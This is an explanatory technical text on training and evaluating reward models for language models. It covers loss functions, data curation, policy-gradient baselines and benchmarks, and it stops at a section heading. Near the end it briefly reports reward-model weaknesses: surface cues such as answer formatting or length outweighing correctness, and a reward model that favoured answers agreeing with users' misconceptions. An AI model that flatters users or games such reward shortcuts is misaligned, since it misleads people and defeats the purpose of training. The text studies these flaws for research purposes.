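Comparing completions two at a time is slow, so Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to rank between four and nine completions to each prompt. A ranking of four gives 6 pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine gives 36, so 33,000 prompts give roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons before ties are removed.

When a prompt has nine completions, each one appears in eight of these pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because it trained on the same completions repeatedly. The team fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update and averaging their losses. The network then processes each completion only once, and a prompt with nine completions counts no more than a prompt with four.

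Another option is to model the whole ranking at once. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the judge picks the best completion, then the best of the rest, and so on. Suppose the scores are 1.2 for the fully correct completion, 0.2 for the one with the wrong year and −0.8 for the confidently wrong one. The judge picks the fully correct completion first with probability 0.67, then the wrong-year completion over the confidently wrong one with probability 0.73, so the whole ranking has a probability of 0.49. With only two completions, the Plackett-Luce model is the same as the Bradley-Terry model. Lambert mentions the Starling models as an early use of this loss.

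Ties need a decision too. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged labellers to mark completions of similar quality as tied, but dropped the ties from training. That loses useful information, since a tie between two wordings of the same correct answer is evidence that the wording shouldn't matter. A soft label can preserve it. Let q be the share of the preference that goes to the first completion, and let Δ be its score minus the other's. The loss becomes

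loss = −q log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) log σ(−Δ)

For a tie, q = 0.5 and the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. The same formula works when labellers disagree. They split four to three on the wedding-dress summaries, so q = 0.57 and the loss is lowest when the scores differ by 0.29. With a hard label from any one of those labellers, the loss would instead keep falling as the preferred summary's score rose further above the other's.

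Labellers who say how strongly they prefer a completion provide more information still. Meta used it for Llama 2 by subtracting a margin m from the gap:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

With a gap of 1 and no margin, the loss is 0.31. With a margin of 3, the gap would have to reach 4 for the same loss, so training pushes the scores further apart when the labeller sees a big difference. *Llama 2* (2023) compares two sets of margins for four strengths of preference, either 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, or 3, 2, 1 and 0. Margins made the helpfulness reward model more accurate on pairs that differed clearly, and the larger set helped more. But the larger set also made the model less accurate on similar pairs, which matters because completions sampled from one policy are often similar. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements with scale.

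### Ratings and labels of correctness

Developers can also label each completion separately instead of comparing pairs. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two such methods alongside the Bradley-Terry loss.

A reward model can be trained by regression on absolute ratings. A person rates a completion, and the loss is the squared difference between that rating and the reward model's score. HelpSteer2, a dataset that Nvidia released in 2024, has ratings from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so a reward model can predict each quality separately before a developer combines the scores. If raters give the fully correct Mars completion a 4 and the wrong-year completion a 2, those scores mean the same as they would for any other prompt. Ratings thus provide a fixed scale, which comparisons lack,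 and can show how much better one completion is than another. However, ratings are inconsistent, which is why Ziegler and colleagues avoided them.

The other method is to train a classifier that predicts whether a completion is correct. The label is 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, the reward model outputs a probability p, and the loss is −log p for a correct completion and −log(1 − p) for an incorrect one. A completion with the wrong year has a loss of 0.11 if its predicted probability is 0.1, and 2.30 if it is 0.9. The score has a clear meaning and doesn't require a second completion for comparison. But with only two labels, the wrong year gets the same label as Io and Europa, and labeling requires knowing the right answer.

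For math problems, developers often train such classifiers to predict at every token whether the final answer is correct. Lambert notes that this method misses faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Process reward models instead grade each step of a solution.

Developers can also train with the Bradley-Terry loss on correctness labels by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one to the same problem. As with any other comparisons, the resulting scores have no fixed zero. Pairs are common even where programs can test answers. *CodeScaler* (2026), for example, trains its reward model for code on pairs of candidate solutions with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

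### From 65,000 comparisons to 26 million

Early reward models were small by today's standards. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on about 65,000 comparisons. They found that doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1%, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. The 6.7-billion-parameter model began to approach the accuracy of a single person.

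To test InstructGPT's reward model, Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, then repeatedly trained models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the others. So the models had learned mostly preferences that the labellers shared, at least among people hired and instructed by one company.

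Disagreement between people limits how high these figures can go. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If labellers are interchangeable, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match a single labeller between 73% and 84% of the time. The match rate would be at the lower end if labellers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and at the upper end if every pair divided labellers to the same degree.

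By 2025 developers had far more data, but much of it was unreliable. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and built a process for deciding which labels to trust.

The first stage went through eight rounds and produced about a million comparisons. For each pair, language models noted the type of task, how controversial it was and what a good answer would need. People then checked some of the pairs. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have code executed to see whether it worked. They could consult language models but had to make the final decision themselves.

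In each round, the team trained a reward model on the pairs that language models had labelled and tested it on the pairs that people had checked. The team then looked for more examples of whatever the reward model got wrong. If it gave the human label a probability of 0.5 or less, a program retrieved eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. If the probability was 0.73, the program retrieved three. Several language models then voted on how to label these new pairs, using similar human-checked examples as a guide.

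The second stage used no human labour. It kept a pair from the remaining millions if the existing label agreed with the best reward model so far, and sent the others to the language models for a new judgment. It also checked for agreement with a separate reward model trained only on human-checked pairs. In the end, 26 million pairs remained. A filter like this removes careless labels, but it probably also removes some pairs on which people truly disagree.

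The team trained seven reward models, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the resulting pairs using the plain Bradley-Terry loss. The best, built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8% across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. On the benchmark of real human preferences, it scored 77.3%, compared with 64.2% for the earlier model. The starting model also mattered, since a Qwen3 model of the same size trained on the same pairs averaged 79.3%.

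Experiments on parts of the process suggest that careful labelling explains most of the improvement. In an early version, adding 12 million unchecked pairs gave no improvement over the small starting dataset, while about 290,000 checked pairs were enough to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. Filtering by language models alone added just 0.1 points. The information and tools available to human labellers also made a large difference. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two completions added 0.4 points to an average of 71.0. Adding the descriptions and guidelines raised the gain to 1.1 points, and adding search engines and other tools, which let labellers check facts instead of relying on memory, raised it to 3.2.

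The team then reversed the labels on many of the 14 million pairs they had rejected and added them to the 26 million to train an eighth, experimental model. It averaged 88.6%, compared with 85.8% for the same starting model trained without the reversed pairs, so a good part of the rejected data seems to have had the better completion marked as worse.

Changes to the loss have a weaker record. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared several published reward models built on the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, and the one with the unmodified loss had the best average score. They caution that this holds only for that family of models. The *CRISP* reward models of September 2026 still use the basic recipe, with the same linear layer and loss.

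## How the score changes the language model

The reward model usually stays fixed while the policy trains. Its scores affect the policy's weights only through a short calculation that the training program repeats for every batch of completions. Some properties of the scores greatly affect the result of that calculation, while others have no effect.

### One training step

Suppose the policy wrote the five Mars completions, and a trained reward model scored the fully correct one 1.2, the hedged one 1.0, the one with the wrong year 0.2, "I don't know" −0.1, and the confidently wrong one −0.8.

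The program first deducts the KL penalty. *Aligning to What?* (2025) gives the adjusted reward for a single completion as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score, π(y | x) and π_ref(y | x) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to completion y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the first step the two policies are identical, so the logarithm is 0 and there is no deduction. If the policy later becomes twice as likely as the reference policy to write the fully correct completion, then with β = 0.1 the deduction is 0.07, and the reward falls from 1.2 to 1.13. If the policy becomes half as likely instead, the reward rises by 0.07. The average of the log ratio over the policy's completions is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy.

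The program then subtracts a baseline. With no deductions yet, the average of the five rewards is 0.3, which leaves advantages of +0.9, +0.7, −0.1, −0.4 and −1.1. For each completion, the program also computes the gradient of its log-probability, the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that completion more likely. It multiplies each gradient by the advantage and takes a small step along the average:

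change in weights ∝ average of A(y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

No gradient passes through the reward model, which contributes one number per completion, just as a person or a rule-based checker would.

The baseline matters because the reward model's scores have no fixed zero. If every score were 10 points higher and the program subtracted nothing, the update would push up the probability of all five completions, including Io and Europa. Over an unlimited number of samples this would do no harm because, as Lambert explains, a baseline that doesn't depend on the completion leaves the expected gradient unchanged. But a real batch is small, and without a baseline the update would depend heavily on which completions the policy happened to write.

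### The objective and its optimum

Repeated over many prompts, these steps push the policy towards a higher value of

expected r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

For a given prompt, the policy that maximises this is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives a short derivation. The objective is the average of r − β log(π/π_ref), and substituting the formula for π* turns it into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only if π equals π*, so that is where the maximum lies. The result is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to work in control theory from 2005 and 2007, and notes that the same distribution is known in physics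 as the Boltzmann distribution.

To see what the formula does, suppose the reference policy writes only the five Mars completions, with the probabilities in the second column:

| Completion | Reference policy | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct (1.2) | 20% | 48% | 70% | 97% |
| Hedged (1.0) | 5% | 10% | 12% | 3% |
| Wrong year (0.2) | 30% | 26% | 14% | under 0.1% |
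| "I don't know" (−0.1) | 5% | 3% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| Confidently wrong (−0.8) | 40% | 13% | 3% | under 0.1% |

At β = 1, the confidently wrong completion is still more common than the hedged one, despite scoring 1.8 points lower, because the reference policy produced it eight times as often. Two completions with the same score keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference policy. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, because Z(x) cancels it, but doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A KL coefficient is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores.

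In practice β is often small. At β = 0.04, a lead of one point would multiply a completion's odds by e^25, or about 72 billion. Lambert notes that many recipes for training reasoning models now drop the penalty, so the optimal policy writes the highest-scoring completion every time. Training normally stops long before the policy reaches the optimum, which is fortunate because learned scores contain errors. The optimum therefore shows the direction of training, but the outcome also depends on how fast the policy changes and which completions it samples during training.

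### Three ways to form the baseline

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, learns its baseline. Another network, the value function, is typically about as large as the policy. It reads the prompt and the text so far and predicts the final reward. The advantage is how far the actual reward exceeds this prediction. PPO also limits how much the policy can learn from one batch. With the common limit of 20%, if a token has a positive advantage and had a probability of 0.30 when the policy wrote it, the update stops pushing the probability higher once it reaches 0.36. This limit allows several updates on the same completions without a change large enough to damage the policy.

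The value function takes up a lot of memory and has to be trained while the policy is changing. *Back to Basics* (2024) argued that language models don't need it, because they start from a pretrained network that already writes well. It treated the whole completion as one action and used REINFORCE, the simplest method of this kind, in which the update is the advantage times the gradient. REINFORCE beat PPO's win rate by 3.2% to 20.3%, depending on the dataset and model.

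The leave-one-out version of REINFORCE subtracts from each completion's score the average score of the other completions for the same prompt. The other four Mars completions average 0.075, so the fully correct one has an advantage of 1.125. With five completions, leave-one-out advantages are always 5/4 of those obtained by subtracting the average of all five, so choosing one method over the other changes the step size slightly.

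Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also samples a group of completions and subtracts the group's average score from each completion's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. It keeps PPO's limit on each update, and normally applies the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss instead of deducting it from the reward. GRPO is now best known for training with rule-based checkers, but *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it, used a learned reward model. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 completions per question and used a KL coefficient of 0.04. One reason it gives for comparing within a group is that reward models also learn from comparisons between answers to the same question.

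### What division by the standard deviation changes

The standard deviation of the five Mars scores is 0.82, using the usual formula for a sample. The three group calculations give these advantages:

| Completion | Score | Minus the average | Leave-one-out | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 1.2 | +0.9 | +1.13 | +1.10 |
| Hedged | 1.0 | +0.7 | +0.88 | +0.86 |
| Wrong year | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
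| "I don't know" | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.50 | −0.49 |
| Confidently wrong | −0.8 | −1.1 | −1.38 | −1.34 |

The columns look alike only because this group's standard deviation happens to be close to 1. Suppose another reward model ranks the completions in the same order but scores them 0.212, 0.210, 0.202, 0.199 and 0.192. Subtracting the average leaves advantages between +0.009 and −0.011, a hundredth of the earlier ones. Dividing them by the group's standard deviation gives the same GRPO column as before.

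GRPO's calculation preserves the order of the scores and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but not the absolute sizes of the gaps or the original zero point. The fully correct completion leads the hedged one by a tenth of the distance between best and worst both before and after the calculation. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves that the squared advantages in a group add up to the same total however small the original differences were, as long as the scores aren't all equal. If seven of eight completions tie and the other scores higher by any margin, the leader gets an advantage of +2.47 and the rest get −0.35.

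With a Bradley-Terry reward model, the gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that a labeller would prefer one completion to the other. A gap of 2 between the fully correct and confidently wrong completions means an 88% chance that the labeller would prefer the first, while a gap of 0.02 means 50.5%. After the division, both gaps produce an equally strong update, even though much of the smaller one may be noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the effect of the division by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Bradley-Terry scores with and without it. Removing the division raised the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat answers, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On mathematics with rewards of 0 or 1, where the checker adds little noise, the division made hardly any difference.

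One argument for keeping the division by the standard deviation is that the policy learns more from a rare success. If one of eight answers to a hard question is correct, that answer gets an advantage of 2.47 with the division and 0.88 without it. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that, for rewards of 0 or 1 and large groups, training with the division maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of p, where p is the success rate on a prompt. One more percentage point then counts about 3.6 times as much on a prompt that the policy solves 2% of the time as on one it solves half the time. It counts equally heavily on a prompt the policy solves 98% of the time, which is harder to justify. In a small experiment on school mathematics in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), removing both the division and a correction for length changed accuracy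 by no more than the variation between random seeds.

The division can also distort rewards whose exact shape matters. The Brier score, a reward for stated probabilities, deducts the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the policy forecasts about 70% for events that happen 70% of the time. When an event happens, raising the forecast improves the score at a rate proportional to 0.3. When it doesn't, lowering the forecast improves the score at a rate proportional to 0.7. Over many events these pushes cancel out, because 0.7 × 0.3 equals 0.3 × 0.7, and the forecast stays at about 70%. But the division makes every push about the same size. Upward pushes still outnumber downward ones 70 to 30, so the forecast drifts towards certainty. *AlphaBet* (2026) observed this drift in a model trained to forecast events. With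 the division, the stated probabilities became too extreme, although the model's top choice was right about as often as before.

### One score for many tokens

GRPO and leave-one-out REINFORCE give every token in a completion the same advantage, so in the completion with the wrong year, "Phobos" gets the same −0.1 as "1867".

This is less crude than it sounds, because other completions in the group contain some of the same tokens. The fully correct and wrong-year completions are identical up to the year, so "Phobos and Deimos, discovered in" gets +0.9 from one and −0.1 from the other, and the total of +0.8 makes those words more likely. The words "The moons of Mars are" also open the confidently wrong completion, which adds −1.1 and brings their total to −0.3. The update therefore makes a harmless opening slightly less likely, while "I'm not certain" gets +0.7. An opening's total depends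 a good deal on luck in any one group, but over many groups it comes to reflect how well the completions that begin with it usually score.

PPO's value function lets it give different credit to different tokens within a single completion. Suppose the three completions that open with "The moons of Mars are" are equally likely. A perfect value function would predict 0.2 after those words, the average of the three scores. After "Phobos and Deimos, discovered in" it would predict 0.7, the average for the two completions that continue this way, and after "1867" it would predict 0.2 again. The credit for each stretch of text is the change in the prediction, so the right moons get +0.5 and the wrong year gets -0.5. In practice, PPO usually blends these changes with the final result, because a real value function makes mistakes. These mistakes are worst early in training. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) points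 out that the predictions at that stage often bear little relation to the final reward, and that the advantages of early tokens are especially noisy.

A reward model produces a score at every token, but standard training uses only the last one. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) compared the scores at the midpoints of two responses to test whether earlier scores also indicate which response is preferred. For a standard reward model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the midpoint score was higher for the preferred response 51.1% of the time, barely better than chance, while the final score was higher 92.6% of the time.

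Nikulkov then added two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss. One penalises the squared difference between the score at each token and the final score, and the other does the same for the scores at neighbouring tokens. Both treat the later score as a fixed target, so each term adjusts only the earlier one. The best prediction under a squared penalty is the average of the possible outcomes, so these terms push each intermediate score towards the expected final score given the text so far. This expected score is by definition a value function, and the two terms have the same form as the two standard losses for training one.

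The Llama model's midpoint accuracy rose to 84.7%, and its final accuracy hardly changed, at 92.5%. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, but a 1.7-billion-parameter one rose only from 52.3% to 57.6%. In one example, a response listing the Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8. The new reward model's score fell sharply at that token and partly recovered as correct numbers followed.

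Such a reward model can also serve as PPO's value function, although ordinary reward models do this poorly unless trained for the role. Using it without further training cut peak memory by 27% and the time per step by 19%, and the policy's reward scores were similar. Another variant trained a small add-on for the value function. A language model judged the resulting policy better than one from standard PPO in 33.7% of cases and worse in 34.3%. The intermediate scores only approximate the expected value of the reward model's own final score, including its mistakes.

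### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can rank every completion correctly and still produce tiny advantages if its scores are nearly equal. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this effect in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* using reward variance, the variance of the scores over completions that the policy writes for a prompt. Reward variance depends on the distances between scores, which don't affect accuracy as long as the order stays the same. For example, the close scores above, from 0.212 to 0.192, rank the Mars completions in the same order as the original scores but have a ten-thousandth of the variance.

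Their main theorem concerns the KL-penalised objective, without division by the standard deviation. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3, where the variance is averaged over the training prompts. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises tenfold. The result applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. To prove it, they show that low variance keeps the gradient from growing quickly once training begins, which a small initial gradient alone wouldn't guarantee.

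Multiplying the scores by a constant also changes their variance, but this affects training in the same way as changing the step size. The experiments therefore put the reward models on a common scale. One reward model can still give the policy's completions more similar scores than another does, for example if most of its range separates texts that the policy rarely writes.

The policy in the main experiment was a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with leave-one-out REINFORCE. A strong existing reward model played the part of the true reward, so that the team could measure true quality exactly. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own completions and existing data, and built one more by squeezing the true rewards closer together without changing their order. Four of the rewards compare as follows:

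| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's completions |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's own completions | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned from existing data only | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, a learned reward model worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's completions. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation shouldn't be taken as a general rule, as Razin and colleagues also note, because these figures come from a handful of reward models, one of them deliberately built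 to be accurate but slow to raise true reward.

Accuracy still matters. In longer runs with the learned reward models, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own score for every policy, but it was inaccurate, and true quality didn't rise to match. The best reward model also varied by policy, so a single benchmark ranking can't identify the best one for every training run.

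GRPO's division restores small advantages to full size. This would probably fix low variance for the squeezed reward, whose small differences are all correct. But an ordinary reward model's small differences are less reliable, and *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that under this division the minimum noise in the update grows as the variance shrinks. It seems better to have a reward model that gives the policy's completions clearly different scores in the first place, which is another reason to train it on-policy.

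### Learned and rule-based rewards under the same training

In comparisons between learned rewards and checkers, the prompts usually differ too, because developers use checkers for mathematics and reward models for chat. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the reward and the prompts separately. Every run in their main comparison started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model, and used PPO without a KL penalty for 15 passes over 5,000 prompts.

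The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from the web with known answers in many subjects, or open-ended chat requests. For the mathematics prompts, a program checked the final answer. For the web questions, a small language model compared the final answer with the reference. The learned reward was the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which scored the whole completion without seeing any reference answer. The results, in percent, include two mathematics tests (MATH500 and the harder AIME), a programming test (HumanEval) and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2:

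| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Web questions | Answer check | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

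The choice of prompts and reward made little difference to performance on mathematics and code. The policy trained on chat requests was never rewarded for matching a known answer, yet it scored within a point of the mathematics-trained policy on MATH500. Chat quality depended on both the prompts and the reward. Replacing the answer check with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval when the prompts were mathematics problems and 12.7 points when they were web questions, where answers can differ more in ways other than the final result.

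The chat result seems to hold with a different judge and with other reward models. Scores were much lower under a second judge, but the chat-trained policy still scored 21.9%, against 8.9% for the policy trained with the mathematics checker. Policies trained with smaller reward models scored 54.0% and 53.5% on AlpacaEval, still far above those trained with either answer check. An 8-billion-parameter policy showed the same pattern.

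It is easier to read too much into the mathematics result. The starting model had not been fine-tuned before, and training on 1,000 chat prompts was enough to raise its MATH500 score from 71.6% to 76.4%. Much of the gain therefore probably came from bringing out skills the model already had, which many different rewards could do. The runs lasted only 60 rounds of sampling and limited completions to 3,072 tokens, so they provide little evidence about the long reasoning runs in which checkers have been most successful. Even in these short runs, training with the checker gave slightly better results on AIME, the hardest of the mathematics tests.

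Yin and colleagues also combined the two rewards. Training on half mathematics and half chat prompts, with the reward model scoring both, gave 78.6% on MATH500 and 54.0% on AlpacaEval. When the checker scored the mathematics half instead, the results were 81.0% and 46.5%. For that run, the team had to divide the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the checker's 0s and 1s. Training first with the checker and then on chat with the reward model gave 83.2% on MATH500, the best of any 4-billion-parameter run, and 48.8% on AlpacaEval.

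## How well reward models judge completions unlike their training data

Before training a policy on a reward model's scores, developers usually test the reward model on comparisons it hasn't seen and count how often the better completion gets the higher score. The result depends on how the test differs from the training data. Different people may have chosen the labels, the prompts may cover new topics, another language model may have written the completions, or the completions may put familiar content in unfamiliar words. A reward model that handles one of these changes well may handle another badly.

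### New people, new prompts and new writers

In early studies, reward models generalised well to new labellers and new prompts. The accuracy of InstructGPT's reward models fell by less than 3 points when predicting the preferences of labellers outside their training groups, and the Reddit-trained reward model of Stiennon and colleagues almost matched a human labeller on news summaries. Both tests differed only mildly from the training conditions, since the new labellers worked under the same instructions as the old ones and the news summaries were short, like those in the training data.

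A reward model can be less accurate when it scores completions from a language model whose outputs weren't in its training data. In the experiment on reward variance by Razin, Wang and colleagues, a reward model trained on the policy's own completions ranked 66.0% of them correctly. One trained without them ranked 58.7% correctly, which nearly halved the advantage over guessing.

Public benchmarks combine these changes. *RewardBench* (2024) collected prompts with one better and one worse completion each, and within a year the leading reward models ranked at least 95% of the pairs correctly. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts. About 70% of them are questions that people had asked chatbots and that no earlier benchmark had used. The completions come mainly from 20 language models. In most of the benchmark, the reward model must score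 one good completion above three bad ones. Reward models that led on the old benchmark scored about 20 points lower on the new one.

That drop overstates the effect of unfamiliar text, because the format is harder too. A reward model that wins 95% of its two-way comparisons would beat three bad completions only 86% of the time if its errors were independent. The subjects also differ in difficulty, as these three scorers show (all figures in percent):

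| Part of RewardBench 2 | Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Older Skywork model, Gemma 2 27B | Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 84.6 | 76.7 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 37.5 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 67.2 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 96.9 | 88.1 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 91.7 | 80.5 |
| Several right answers | 81.2 | 81.8 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 75.3 | 79.5 |

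The precise instructions are constraints such as answering without the letter "u", which a short program can check perfectly. The last part uses prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". To do well, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, by a gap larger than the spread among the right answers. Otherwise training would push the policy to prefer "red" over "green" about as strongly as it pushed it to prefer a right answer over a wrong one.

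The top score has hardly risen since. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) reported 85.0% for a generative grader with 27 billion parameters, less than a point above the score of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model from 2025.

### The same content in different words

A policy's wording keeps changing during training, so a reward model should give the same score to two wordings of the same answer. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested this by altering the original RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which completion is better. Some changes were natural, such as paraphrases and typing errors, and others were artificial, such as surrounding the text with ten quotation marks or adding the comment "# bad" to every line of correct code.

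All ten reward models lost accuracy, sometimes doing worse than guessing. Among the seven that output a single number, the originally most accurate model lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes.

In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every correct solution gave its answer in a box and every incorrect one gave it under the heading "# Answer". A reward model could therefore pick the correct solution by recognising the box. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell in one case from over 95% to 73%.

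They then tried to train the weakness away. Starting from a dataset of rated completions, they had a language model paraphrase each one and used the loss

(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

where s is the human rating, ỹ is the paraphrase of y, and α, which they set to 10, controls how strongly the loss penalises different scores for the two wordings. The results in percent, before and after the changes to the text, were:

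| Part of RewardBench | Standard training, original text | Standard training, altered text | With paraphrase term, original text | With paraphrase term, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The extra term raised accuracy on the altered text in every subject except safety, which the training data didn't cover, but lowered accuracy on the original text in every subject. It also helped with changes that look nothing like a paraphrase.

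The large drops come mostly from the stranger alterations. The standard reward model dropped only about 5 points on ordinary chat when the text was just paraphrased, and few policies write in scrambled letters at the start of training. But the paraphrase term also helped on ordinary text. When each reward model was used to pick the best of 64 completions or to choose examples for further fine-tuning, a language-model judge preferred the results from the paraphrase-trained model in up to 59% of cases. These tests predate Skywork-Reward-V2, and better data may have made newer reward models less brittle.

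### Length, formatting and agreement

People often prefer longer and better-formatted answers, sometimes for good reasons, so a reward model can learn to score length and formatting directly. To measure this, a researcher has to change the style of an answer without changing whether it is right.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. For most subjects, GPT-4o wrote both answers, so that a reward model could not pass by telling a strong model's writing from a weak model's. In one example, a reward model scored three short descriptions of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which said the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the description wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a vague closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics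 to the wrong description raised its score to 4.66.

The benchmark includes three versions of every answer: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. For the chat questions, the correct answers averaged 40, 351 and 423 tokens respectively. Comparing short answers with detailed plain-text ones tests the effect of length, and comparing plain text with Markdown mainly tests the effect of formatting. Each question has three correct and three incorrect versions, which give nine pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. In the easy pairs the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in the normal pairs the styles match, and in the hard pairs the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style.

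*Patterning in Practice* (2026), a paper on removing biases from reward models, reproduces scores for older and newer reward models, here in percent:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork model, Gemma 2 27B | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Nemotron 340B | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |

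The older Skywork model scored below 50% on the hard pairings, so style outweighed correctness more often than not. The gap between easy and hard pairings shrank from 47 points to 22 in the newer 8-billion-parameter model. The training data seems to explain much of this change. *Patterning in Practice* trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on the older Skywork data and got 42.4% on the hard pairings, almost the same as the 27-billion-parameter model, while a model with only 0.6 billion parameters scored 54.8% after training on the newer data. According to *Skill-RM*, the best Skywork-Reward-V2 model, built on Llama 3.1, averages 92.8% over all three levels, so it must score at least 78% on the hard pairings even if its scores on the easy and normal ones are perfect.

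The benchmark tests more than style, because detail is often useful and the hard pairings assume that no amount of it makes up for an error. This assumption is reasonable for facts, code and mathematics, but a labeller might disagree if the error was small. In the chat questions, the detailed incorrect answers are also about 16% longer than the detailed correct ones, so even the normal pairings differ slightly in length.

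Measuring a reward model's preference for agreement with the user takes a different test, in which the user states an opinion and one of the completions endorses it. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user asserted one of them. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation about 95% of the time. Some of this may have been a preference for detail, but for the hardest misconceptions, the agreeing answer still won about 45% of the time against a correction that explained the mistake. A preference for confident wording is a related problem that matters most for hedged answers.

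### Every possible one-token answer

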